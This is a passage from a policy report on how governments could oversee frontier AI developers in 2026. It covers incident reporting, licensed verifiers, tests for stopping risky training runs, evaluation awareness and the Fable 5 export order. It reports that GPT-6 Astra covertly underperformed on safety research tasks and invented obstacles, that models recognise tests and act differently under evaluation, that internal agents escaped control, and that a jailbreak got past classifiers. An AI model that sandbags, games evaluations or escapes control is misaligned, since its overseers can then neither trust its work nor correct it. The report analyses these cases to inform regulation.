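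SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries would give the federal government similar information. But in both cases companies assess themselves, and Arnold and Llerena warn that if the law sets no minimum standard for such assessments, companies have a reason to make them less thorough. Quarterly summaries are also so infrequent that the whole episode at OpenAI, from the first escape in May to the discovery in July, could have fallen between two of them.

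California keeps incident reports and risk summaries out of its public records, which should make companies more candid. The California Legislature allowed officials to share the reports with the federal government, but the secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to judge whether the system works. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

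### Auditors and licensed verifiers

An auditor can look for problems that a company has not reported. The US federal government does not yet require AI developers to hire auditors, but the largest have promised to do so under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

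Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the auditors may begin work before they know which standards to apply. How useful the auditors are will depend mostly on their contracts. An auditor with the terms that METR accepted in July could work carefully and still have no right to ask what managers knew in May.

California is also preparing for audits. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, two laws that Newsom signed in September create a framework for audits, a state register of auditors and standards for their independence. Nine days later, Newsom asked state agencies how to require outside evaluators at AI companies. In 2024, he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly audits of the largest developers.

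The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside check. Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. A company could pass this audit by following a weak framework, so the very largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and the precautions are adequate.

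Verifiers would have much stronger rights than METR had. The developer would have to give them unredacted records and access to systems and staff. It could impose security rules to protect its secrets, but verifiers would have to describe in their reports any important limit on their access. They would send these reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit them first. Verifiers would report at least every six months, and within seven days if they decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. They would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could consider an emergency order.

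A verifier with these rights could have questioned the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May. It might still have missed the problem, because the company's own leaders did not understand what their staff had found. A verifier that visited twice a year would probably not have learned of the problem in time, but one with continuous access to security alerts would have had a good chance of doing so.

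The developer chooses and pays its verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to please the companies. The bill tries to counter this with rules on conflicts of interest and by requiring the Commerce Department to revoke the licence of a verifier that approved a model with inadequate precautions. However, verifiers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Immunity may be necessary to attract any verifiers, since few could insure themselves against a catastrophe, but it would leave the threat of losing their licence as the main deterrent to lax assessments.

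A developer that refused access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The smallest company in the top tier spends an average of about $9 million a day on AI, so the maximum penalty would add about 11 per cent to its AI costs. The attorney general could also ask a court to order access.

The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write the rules, and developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the department licensed the first available one. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the department and developers used all the time allowed, verifiers would start work in mid-2028 or later.

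### Employees who report concerns

Employees may know of a danger that their company has decided not to report or has argued it need not report. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities, or people with responsibility inside the company, about a catastrophic risk. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem while doing other work may have no protection under this law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed the group of eligible employees and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted.

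The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection. It would let employees, like any member of the public, report an incident confidentially, but it would not stop an employer that found out from dismissing them. The Commerce Department would have to review every incident report from a developer but could choose whether to review one from anybody else.

A dispute at OpenAI has made the question more urgent. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests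 before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI has good reason to control sensitive information, since details of its models would help competitors and thieves. But researchers who deal with outside evaluators now have reason to wonder how much they can safely tell them. It is unclear whether SB 53 would protect such disclosures, because the law protects reports to government and within the company, and METR is a private organisation. Congress or California could extend protection to anything an employee tells an approved auditor or verifier in good faith. Companies could still protect their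 secrets, because the auditors and verifiers would have a legal duty of confidentiality.

### The comparison with air accidents

When an aircraft crashes in the United States, federal law lets the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), without the airline's permission, enter the site, examine and test the wreckage, inspect records, and subpoena documents and witnesses. Airlines must notify the board immediately of accidents and of certain serious incidents, such as a flight control failure, even if nobody is hurt. They must also preserve the wreckage and flight recorders.

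The manufacturer and the airline usually take part in the investigation because they know the aircraft best, but the board decides what to investigate and writes the report. Courts cannot admit that report as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to be defensive.

A board with similar powers over AI could have examined OpenAI's records from May, questioned the staff who let the test continue on 27 June, and run the internal model under controlled conditions. The FRONTIER Act would not create a board like this. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment from a verifier after an incident, and could demand the verifier's evidence. But officials would have no general power to investigate for themselves, and verifiers would assess only the largest developers. If a smaller company had a similar incident, the government would depend on the company's own report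 and whatever it could learn through general powers such as Alabama's.

An AI board would need scarce and expensive skills, and computing can be expensive too. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, which OpenAI provided free. Companies would also worry that investigators might leak their methods, but aircraft makers have valuable designs too and have lived with compulsory investigations for decades. A more serious limitation is that investigators arrive after an accident. Their findings can make the next project safer, but a government still needs early reports to stop a dangerous project before it does harm.

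### Problems that companies miss

All these duties depend on the company noticing when something has gone wrong. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10 per cent when it was to make AI safer. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles.

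OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The company did not find the exact cause, but it linked the behaviour to the model's ethical doubts about some of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. It said that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The harm was modest, but a model that quietly does poor safety work could also weaken the tests that the company and the government rely on.

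A company can report only the incidents it notices. An honest company whose monitors catch one incident in five will report a fifth of its incidents, and it will appear safer than a competitor that has the same number of incidents but catches most of them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72-hour reporting period begins only when a developer learns of an incident, so better monitoring leads to more reports and more scrutiny.

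Verifiers could correct for this by placing known examples of misbehaviour among a model's ordinary work, without telling the staff who run the monitors, and counting how many the company finds. If it found 20 out of 100, officials would know that few reports of misbehaviour in a quarter were weak evidence that little had occurred. The test would be less reliable for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, which in May 2026 probably included a message board run by AI agents.

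## Deciding that a project is too risky to continue

Once officials understand a project, they have to decide whether it may continue. A developer can manage many risks by filtering dangerous requests, limiting who uses a model or guarding its weights more closely. A risk is unmanageable if no available precaution would reduce it to an acceptable level. Sixteen AI companies accepted roughly this idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds, according to ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

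The promise was voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds, although the UK government said the companies would take advice from governments where appropriate. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) noted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that Anthropic's policy at the time let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was overtaking it. A government needs a test written into law if it is to stop a project when the developer objects.

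### Four possible tests

One option is to name an amount of harm and require that it be imminent. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, takes this approach for emergency orders. Its figures are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 uses similar figures, and would let only a federal judge suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. Reporters called those figures high, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

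The government carries the burden of proof under both bills. That burden is less precise than a damage figure makes it look, because officials must also show that the harm is likely enough. The FRONTIER Act requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but gives no percentage, so an official could not tell from the text whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths is material.

Another option is to weigh risks against benefits. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected damage is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet estimate these chances well enough to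 tell the two cases apart.

The comparison also lets a model with large benefits pass even when the developer could cheaply reduce its risks. In the first case, a $1 million precaution that halved the risk would reduce expected damage by $5 billion, but the model passes without it. US chemicals law avoids this problem. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must decide whether a new chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering costs or other non-risk factors, according to the text on govinfo.

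Officials could instead look for a dangerous ability without adequate safeguards, such as a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen and has filters that users can easily get around. They would not have to predict whether anyone will try to make one. Anthropic (2026) proposed something close to this in June. Under that proposal, an agency could act if the developer's risk assessment or an outside evaluator found a "significant risk" of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could also act if the evaluation was missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access.

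Anthropic suggested that lawmakers might prevent overreach by barring the agency from relying on its own assessment of the risk. That would leave the agency unable to act if a competent evaluator missed the danger. It might be fairer for the government to have to prove that the model has the ability and for the developer to have to prove that its safeguards work, since each would be proving what it is best placed to know.

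Finally, the law could stop any project whose developer fails to show that it is safe. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models comes closest to this. Companies that sign it may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They must leave a safety margin for mistakes in testing and for safeguards that fail, and explain their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. But each company sets the criteria and decides for itself whether its model meets them.

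| Test | Who must prove what | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent harm above a set figure | The government must show that the harm is likely enough and close enough | The project continues |
| Risks greater than benefits | Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier weighs them | The result depends on how cautious the verifier is |
| Dangerous ability without adequate safeguards | The government or an evaluator must show the danger, though the law could make the developer defend its safeguards | The project usually continues |
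| No adequate proof of safety | The developer must show that the risk is acceptable | The project stops |

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, as American regulators found with chemicals. The EPA once had to show that a new chemical might be dangerous before it could order tests, which was hard to do without test data. The Environmental Defense Fund called this a catch-22. Since Congress changed the law in 2016, the EPA has had to make a finding on a new chemical's safety before the chemical can go on the market, and insufficient information is itself a reason to restrict it. An AI regulator would face the EPA's old problem if it had to prove danger before it could demand a developer's test results.

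### When a danger becomes imminent

Suppose a training run is a third complete and the model cannot yet do anything dangerous. Officials might find it impossible to show imminent harm, because a disaster would require the developer to finish the model and someone to misuse it or lose control of it. By the time officials have test results, the finished model's weights may already exist, and the largest sites could complete a run before officials had held a hearing.

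"Imminent" has several meanings in American law. In 1996 the Supreme Court considered a claim by KFC against the previous owners of a polluted site that KFC had already cleaned up. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond (2018), the Court said that a danger is imminent only if it "threatens to occur immediately", and that the threat must exist now, although its effects may come later.

The waste law in that case is broader than this suggests, because it covers waste that "may present" an imminent danger. EPA's *Use of Administrative Orders under RCRA Section 7003* (1997) explains that the agency uses the same phrase when it orders companies to deal with dangerous waste. The Environmental Law Institute (2024) quotes a reading under which a reasonable prospect of future harm is enough, as long as the threat is near-term.

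The rule for food and drugs suits AI better. The Food and Drug Administration can declare an imminent hazard "at any point in the chain of events" that may lead to harm, according to eCFR's *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions*, a collection of federal rules. The agency must have enough evidence of a significant threat, and the danger must be one that should not be allowed to continue during a hearing. A training run could be an early event in such a chain. Officials would still need to obtain the missing evidence, but they could act before the final event.

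The FRONTIER Act could support either approach. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one and does not define "impending". On a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the disaster may be a year away. A judge might instead take "imminent" to mean that the disaster must be close. Congress could settle this by allowing an order when waiting would make the harm much harder to prevent. That would cover a model whose weights the developer is about to publish, even if nobody is likely to misuse it for months.

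Testing during training can also provide evidence earlier. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in 2025 OpenAI planned to repeat its danger tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic each time it quadrupled and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A developer that tested at each quadrupling within a single run might test at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and not again until 10^26, so three-quarters of the computation up to that point would take place between the two tests. Testing at each doubling would reduce this to half.

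Before training begins, officials have only forecasts. The EU code requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their existing models have reached. A regulator could cite that estimate when asking for stronger precautions before training starts.

### The case against a looser test

A test that allows forecasts as evidence could let officials stop research on speculation. Every record-breaking training run is likely to produce a more capable model than the last, so an official could cite that trend to object to all of them. The developer could not disprove the prediction without training the model. Officials might also use a vague power to punish a company they disliked or protect its competitor. Belfield, who favours risk assessments before training, agrees that rules should be proportionate so that they do not slow low-risk runs.

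Anthropic's June proposal lists several protections against such abuse. The agency might have to go to court for every order, and would have to hold models with equivalent abilities to the same standard. If the risk was imminent, the agency could restrict a model provisionally, but the restriction would lapse unless a court upheld it. Anthropic has an interest in limiting its regulator's powers, but these protections would be just as useful to its smaller competitors.

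The objection is strongest before training, when there are no results to examine, and much weaker once a model has completed dangerous tasks in a test. The law could therefore require much more evidence for a ban than for a mild measure, such as an extra test halfway through a training run. How much more depends on how often warnings are wrong.

### How often a warning would be wrong

Suppose that 2 of every 100 training runs are dangerous. A test catches 90 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. On average, this gives

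correct warnings = 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

false warnings = 98 × 0.1 = 9.8

The test flags about 12 of every 100 runs, but only about one warning in six is right, because harmless runs are so much more common that even the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the dangerous ones. The test also misses one dangerous run in every 500 runs tested.

Whether officials should act on such a warning depends on the costs of each mistake. If p is the chance that a flagged run is dangerous, M the cost of missing a danger and W the cost of a wrong stop, stopping the run is worthwhile when

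p × M > (1 − p) × W.

In this example p is about 0.16, so officials should stop the run if a missed danger would cost more than 5.4 times as much as a wrong stop. At the rental price assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If a wrong stop wasted the full $140 million, stopping would be justified when a missed danger would cause more than about $760 million in damage, which is below the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion. But this assumes that every dangerous model would cause the damage if not stopped. If only one in ten would, the damage would have to exceed about $7.6 billion to justify stopping.

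The share of dangerous runs matters just as much, and nobody knows it:

| Dangerous runs per 100 | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right | How many times costlier a missed danger must be to justify a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 8% | 11 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 16% | 5.4 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 50% | 1 |

People who disagree about AI risk can therefore accept the same test result and still disagree about what to do. Someone who thinks 1 run in 100 is dangerous will expect most warnings to be false alarms, while someone who thinks 10 in 100 are dangerous will expect half of the warnings to be correct.

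A short pause costs less than a permanent stop, because the developer can resume from a checkpoint. Keeping 100,000 H100s idle for a week costs about $34 million at the same rental price, not counting the harm to the developer's competitive position. Officials could use that week to test a flagged run again. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, both tests would flag 1.62 dangerous runs and 0.98 harmless ones per 100 runs, so about five warnings in eight would be right. Missed dangers would rise from 0.2 to 0.38 per 100 runs, because the second test would clear some dangerous runs that the first had caught.

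Independence is hard to achieve. If a model behaves well because it recognises one test, it may well recognise the other.

### What tests of dangerous abilities can establish

When a model completes a dangerous task in a test, officials know that it can do it, but they learn less when it fails. The testers may not have found the right instructions or tools, the model may improve with further training, or it may have deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

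Hastings-Woodhouse argues that many tests in 2025 set tasks far easier than causing a catastrophe. Officials can use such tests to clear a weak model that fails them. Once models pass, officials need harder tests, such as whether a model could guide an amateur through every step of making and using a biological weapon. Those tests are likely to be expensive.

Tests of how a model behaves, as opposed to what it can do, can also miss rare dangerous actions. If a model takes a dangerous action in a share p of tasks, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5 per cent when p is 3/n. After 1,000 tests without a dangerous action, officials can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a model doing a million tasks a day could still take up to about 3,000 dangerous actions daily. These figures hold only if the model behaves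 in tests as it does in ordinary use.

### Models that recognise tests

Many models can tell tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, covering both conversations and work by agents, and asked 12 models which records came from tests. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test was rated as more test-like than a randomly chosen real record between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

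The researchers asked the models directly, so the experiment shows that models can recognise tests, but not that they do so unprompted. Evidence from inside a model suggests that some do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements in which internal signs of test recognition appeared in about 26 per cent of problems from a standard programming test, 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding, and under 1 per cent of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

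There is less agreement about whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots and faced hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 per cent of the others. This correlation does not show that recognising a test made the model safer, because the model may have mentioned tests most often when the danger was obvious. In one episode it wrote that refusing might be the correct answer, then did the hazardous task anyway.

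Experiments that alter a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence that this awareness affects how the model behaves. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes work in which Anthropic adjusted the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it voiced less awareness of being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions.

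Other researchers have found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that reasoning about tests had little influence on how several open models behaved. Another team found that such reasoning made the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. The effect probably varies by model and test, so a regulator can't correct every result by a fixed amount.

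Checking a model's written reasoning for mentions of tests will not reveal every case in which the model recognizes one. The same review describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents about how tests work, and the models then scored as safer without mentioning that they might be in a test. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model showed significant awareness of tests but did not always mention it.

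This could greatly weaken the test in the worked example. If recognition cut the share of dangerous runs that the test caught from 90 to 50 per cent, the test would miss one of the two dangerous runs, and only about one warning in eleven would be right. Officials who saw mostly false alarms might start to ignore the warnings, even though the test would be missing more real dangers than before.

Sometimes a test yields no usable result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developer intends) because the model seemed to recognise the test. If the government had to prove danger, it would have no evidence after such a refusal and the project would continue, whereas the refusal could stop the project if the developer had to prove safety.

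Evaluators with access to a model's internals can partly overcome this problem. The same paper describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. An evaluator who can only send the model questions cannot do this, which is a good reason for the law to give verifiers deeper access.

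### Safety cases

Since no single test is enough, some researchers want developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear plant operators already prepare safety cases. An AI developer might argue that its model cannot help make a biological weapon, or that it can, but filters and monitoring would stop anyone who tried. An assessor can then examine each step of the argument and look for evidence against it.

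Much of this is in the EU code. Before selling a model, a company must explain why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable changes would invalidate that explanation. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test, so that the AI Office does not have to rely on the company's summary. If the explanation no longer holds, perhaps because of a serious incident, the company must update it. The full report is due only when the model goes on sale, and the AI Office can allow a further 15 business days.

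Belfield would require a risk assessment before training, possibly in the form of a safety case, covering the abilities the developer expects, the developer's security and its plans for testing. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separate safety cases before training, after the main phase of training, before internal use and whenever the model gains new access. That proposal is for a government-run project whose board would need a supermajority to approve each step, but a regulator could use the same stages for private companies. The case made before training could be limited to showing that training up to the next checkpoint is safe and that the developer would stop if tests there gave a bad result.

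The conclusions of these cases are hard to compare with a legal limit. US reactor designers must show that a major core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. AI developers mostly describe risk in words. After models misbehaved in hacking tests in 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It was right to revise its estimate, but a regulator cannot tell whether "low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

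Hastings-Woodhouse concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time, and that a project which insisted on one would probably have to pause. Requiring a full safety case from every developer today could therefore amount to a ban on the most advanced training runs. People who think a catastrophe is likely may want such a ban. Those who think it unlikely will prefer to make the government prove the danger, but the government may be unable to do so if a model can recognise when it is being tested.

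## Powers to block AI models that already exist in law

No US federal law makes any official responsible for deciding whether an AI model is too dangerous to use. When the government wanted two models offline in June 2026, it relied on export law, which exists to keep weapons and sensitive technology out of foreign hands. Both models were offline within hours, but the legal basis was doubtful, and the order let the company's American staff keep training and using them internally. The EU has had broader powers since August 2026, but they mostly apply to models that companies sell.

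### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that could help with a cyberattack. A jailbreak is a method of getting round safeguards.

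A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to show their most capable models to the government up to 30 days early. Anthropic had told officials several times about its plans for Fable and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Then Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the White House that its researchers had found a jailbreak.

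| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 June, evening | Amazon gave officials its report on the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | By Anthropic's account, officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | A letter from the Commerce Department imposed export controls |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lost access to Fable |
| 26 June | Commerce let selected organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos |
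| 30 June | Commerce lifted the remaining controls |
| 1 July | Fable returned to general sale |

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

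The order did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A developer that had already verified its American customers could have kept serving them, and the government would have needed some other power to stop it.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports Sacks's account that Amodei refused and the government reluctantly imposed the controls. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official whoFold Politico that the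 controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter. He cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, as Freifeld reported for Reuters.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and officials had described it only verbally. After studying Amazon's report, the company acknowledged that Fable had found several vulnerabilities and had written code showing how to exploit one. When it gave other models the same problems, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could write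 the same exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

These comparisons are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave an attacker little that was new, but weaker evidence about what the same jailbreak would have achieved on harder targets. To test this, the blogger thezvi proposed in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that testers take software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot. They would attack it through Fable using Amazon's jailbreak and compare the result with attempts using the weaker models. Officials deciding whether to withdraw a model need this kind of evidence because it shows how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do.

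The Commerce Department's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later examined Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. This finding makes it harder to defend withdrawing the model worldwide on a few hours' notice, although a single gap in strong safeguards can still be dangerous.

### The terms of release

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests from programmers than before, and Fable passes all blocked requests to an older model.

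According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Reuters). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and a share of its computing power for testing.

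The government had obtained commitments about future models, though no statute required such commitments. According to CNA, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

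The threat probably makes companies more cooperative, but they have no published standard to follow. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, but did not explain how anyone would measure that level. In June, four members of Congress had asked Lutnick what the criteria were and whether his department had tested every comparable model against them. The signers of their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), include Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, two Republican sponsors of the FRONTIER Act.

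### The legal route

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. The department sets out the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations. Most of these rules apply to items on a published list, and adding an item usually takes months.

An "is informed" letter is much faster. The department tells one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement applies immediately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In June 2026, it used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time.

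Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. One was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for applying the section to all foreigners. A Canadian programmer does not obviously pose a risk of Chinese espionage. Axios also reported that Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries.

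The other ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The four members of Congress read the same section as requiring an interagency and public notice process before officials can name a technology as emerging, and they asked whether the department had followed it. Kessler later told the House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not need one. Kessler may be right about the letters in general, but that does not settle whether section 4817 required a review for this order.

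The department relied on the "deemed export" rule to reach foreigners inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, letting an engineer from India read controlled chip designs in California counts as an export to India. The rule does not apply to releases to US citizens or permanent residents.

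### Whether using a model is an export

The main argument against the order, set out in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is that people who use a model over the internet never receive it. A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access to it is not enough. Someone who uses Fable sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer. The weights, design and source code stay where they are, so on this argument nothing has been released.

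The bureau's past advice supports this. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it issued opinions that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code, and Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on the bureau's website in June. The Remote Access Security Act also supports this, since the House would probably not have voted in January to give the department a power it already had.

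The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can reproduce much of a model's ability through distillation, by training another model on its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. A determined engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from its runnable version, yet the regulations expressly say that giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version is not a deemed export. If the chance of laborious reconstruction does not make that a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should do so for AI.

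Some arithmetic shows how far the reply from distillation could go. Suppose that a laboratory wants 10 billion tokens of Fable's answers. One customer who receives 100 answers a day of 1,000 tokens each would need

10,000,000,000 / (100 × 1,000) = 100,000 days,

or about 274 years. A laboratory with 1,000 accounts would need only 100 days. Distillation is therefore a good reason to make developers look for groups of accounts that collect answers in bulk. It is a poor reason to treat each foreigner's question as an export.

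Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests another argument the government could make. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might itself count as technology, and the user does receive the answer. This argument is more convincing, but it covers only dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute. Lutnick's letter also named the two models but no controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

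The regulations exempt published software, which gave Anthropic another possible defence. If letting people query a model counts as publishing it, Anthropic had already published Fable to hundreds of millions of people. But people can normally pass on published software freely, and customers cannot do that with a hosted model.

A court might have settled some of this, but the case ended before any judge ruled on the order. On 23 June Legion, a small American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian programmers in Canada, sued the Commerce Department in Washington. Legion said it had instantly lost the tool at the centre of its work and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It argued that the order exceeded the department's authority. Legion voluntarily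 dropped its claims after the department lifted the controls, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

The department can therefore try the same approach again, and a challenger would face the same problem. An order that lasts less than three weeks can do great damage and still end before a court decides whether it was lawful.

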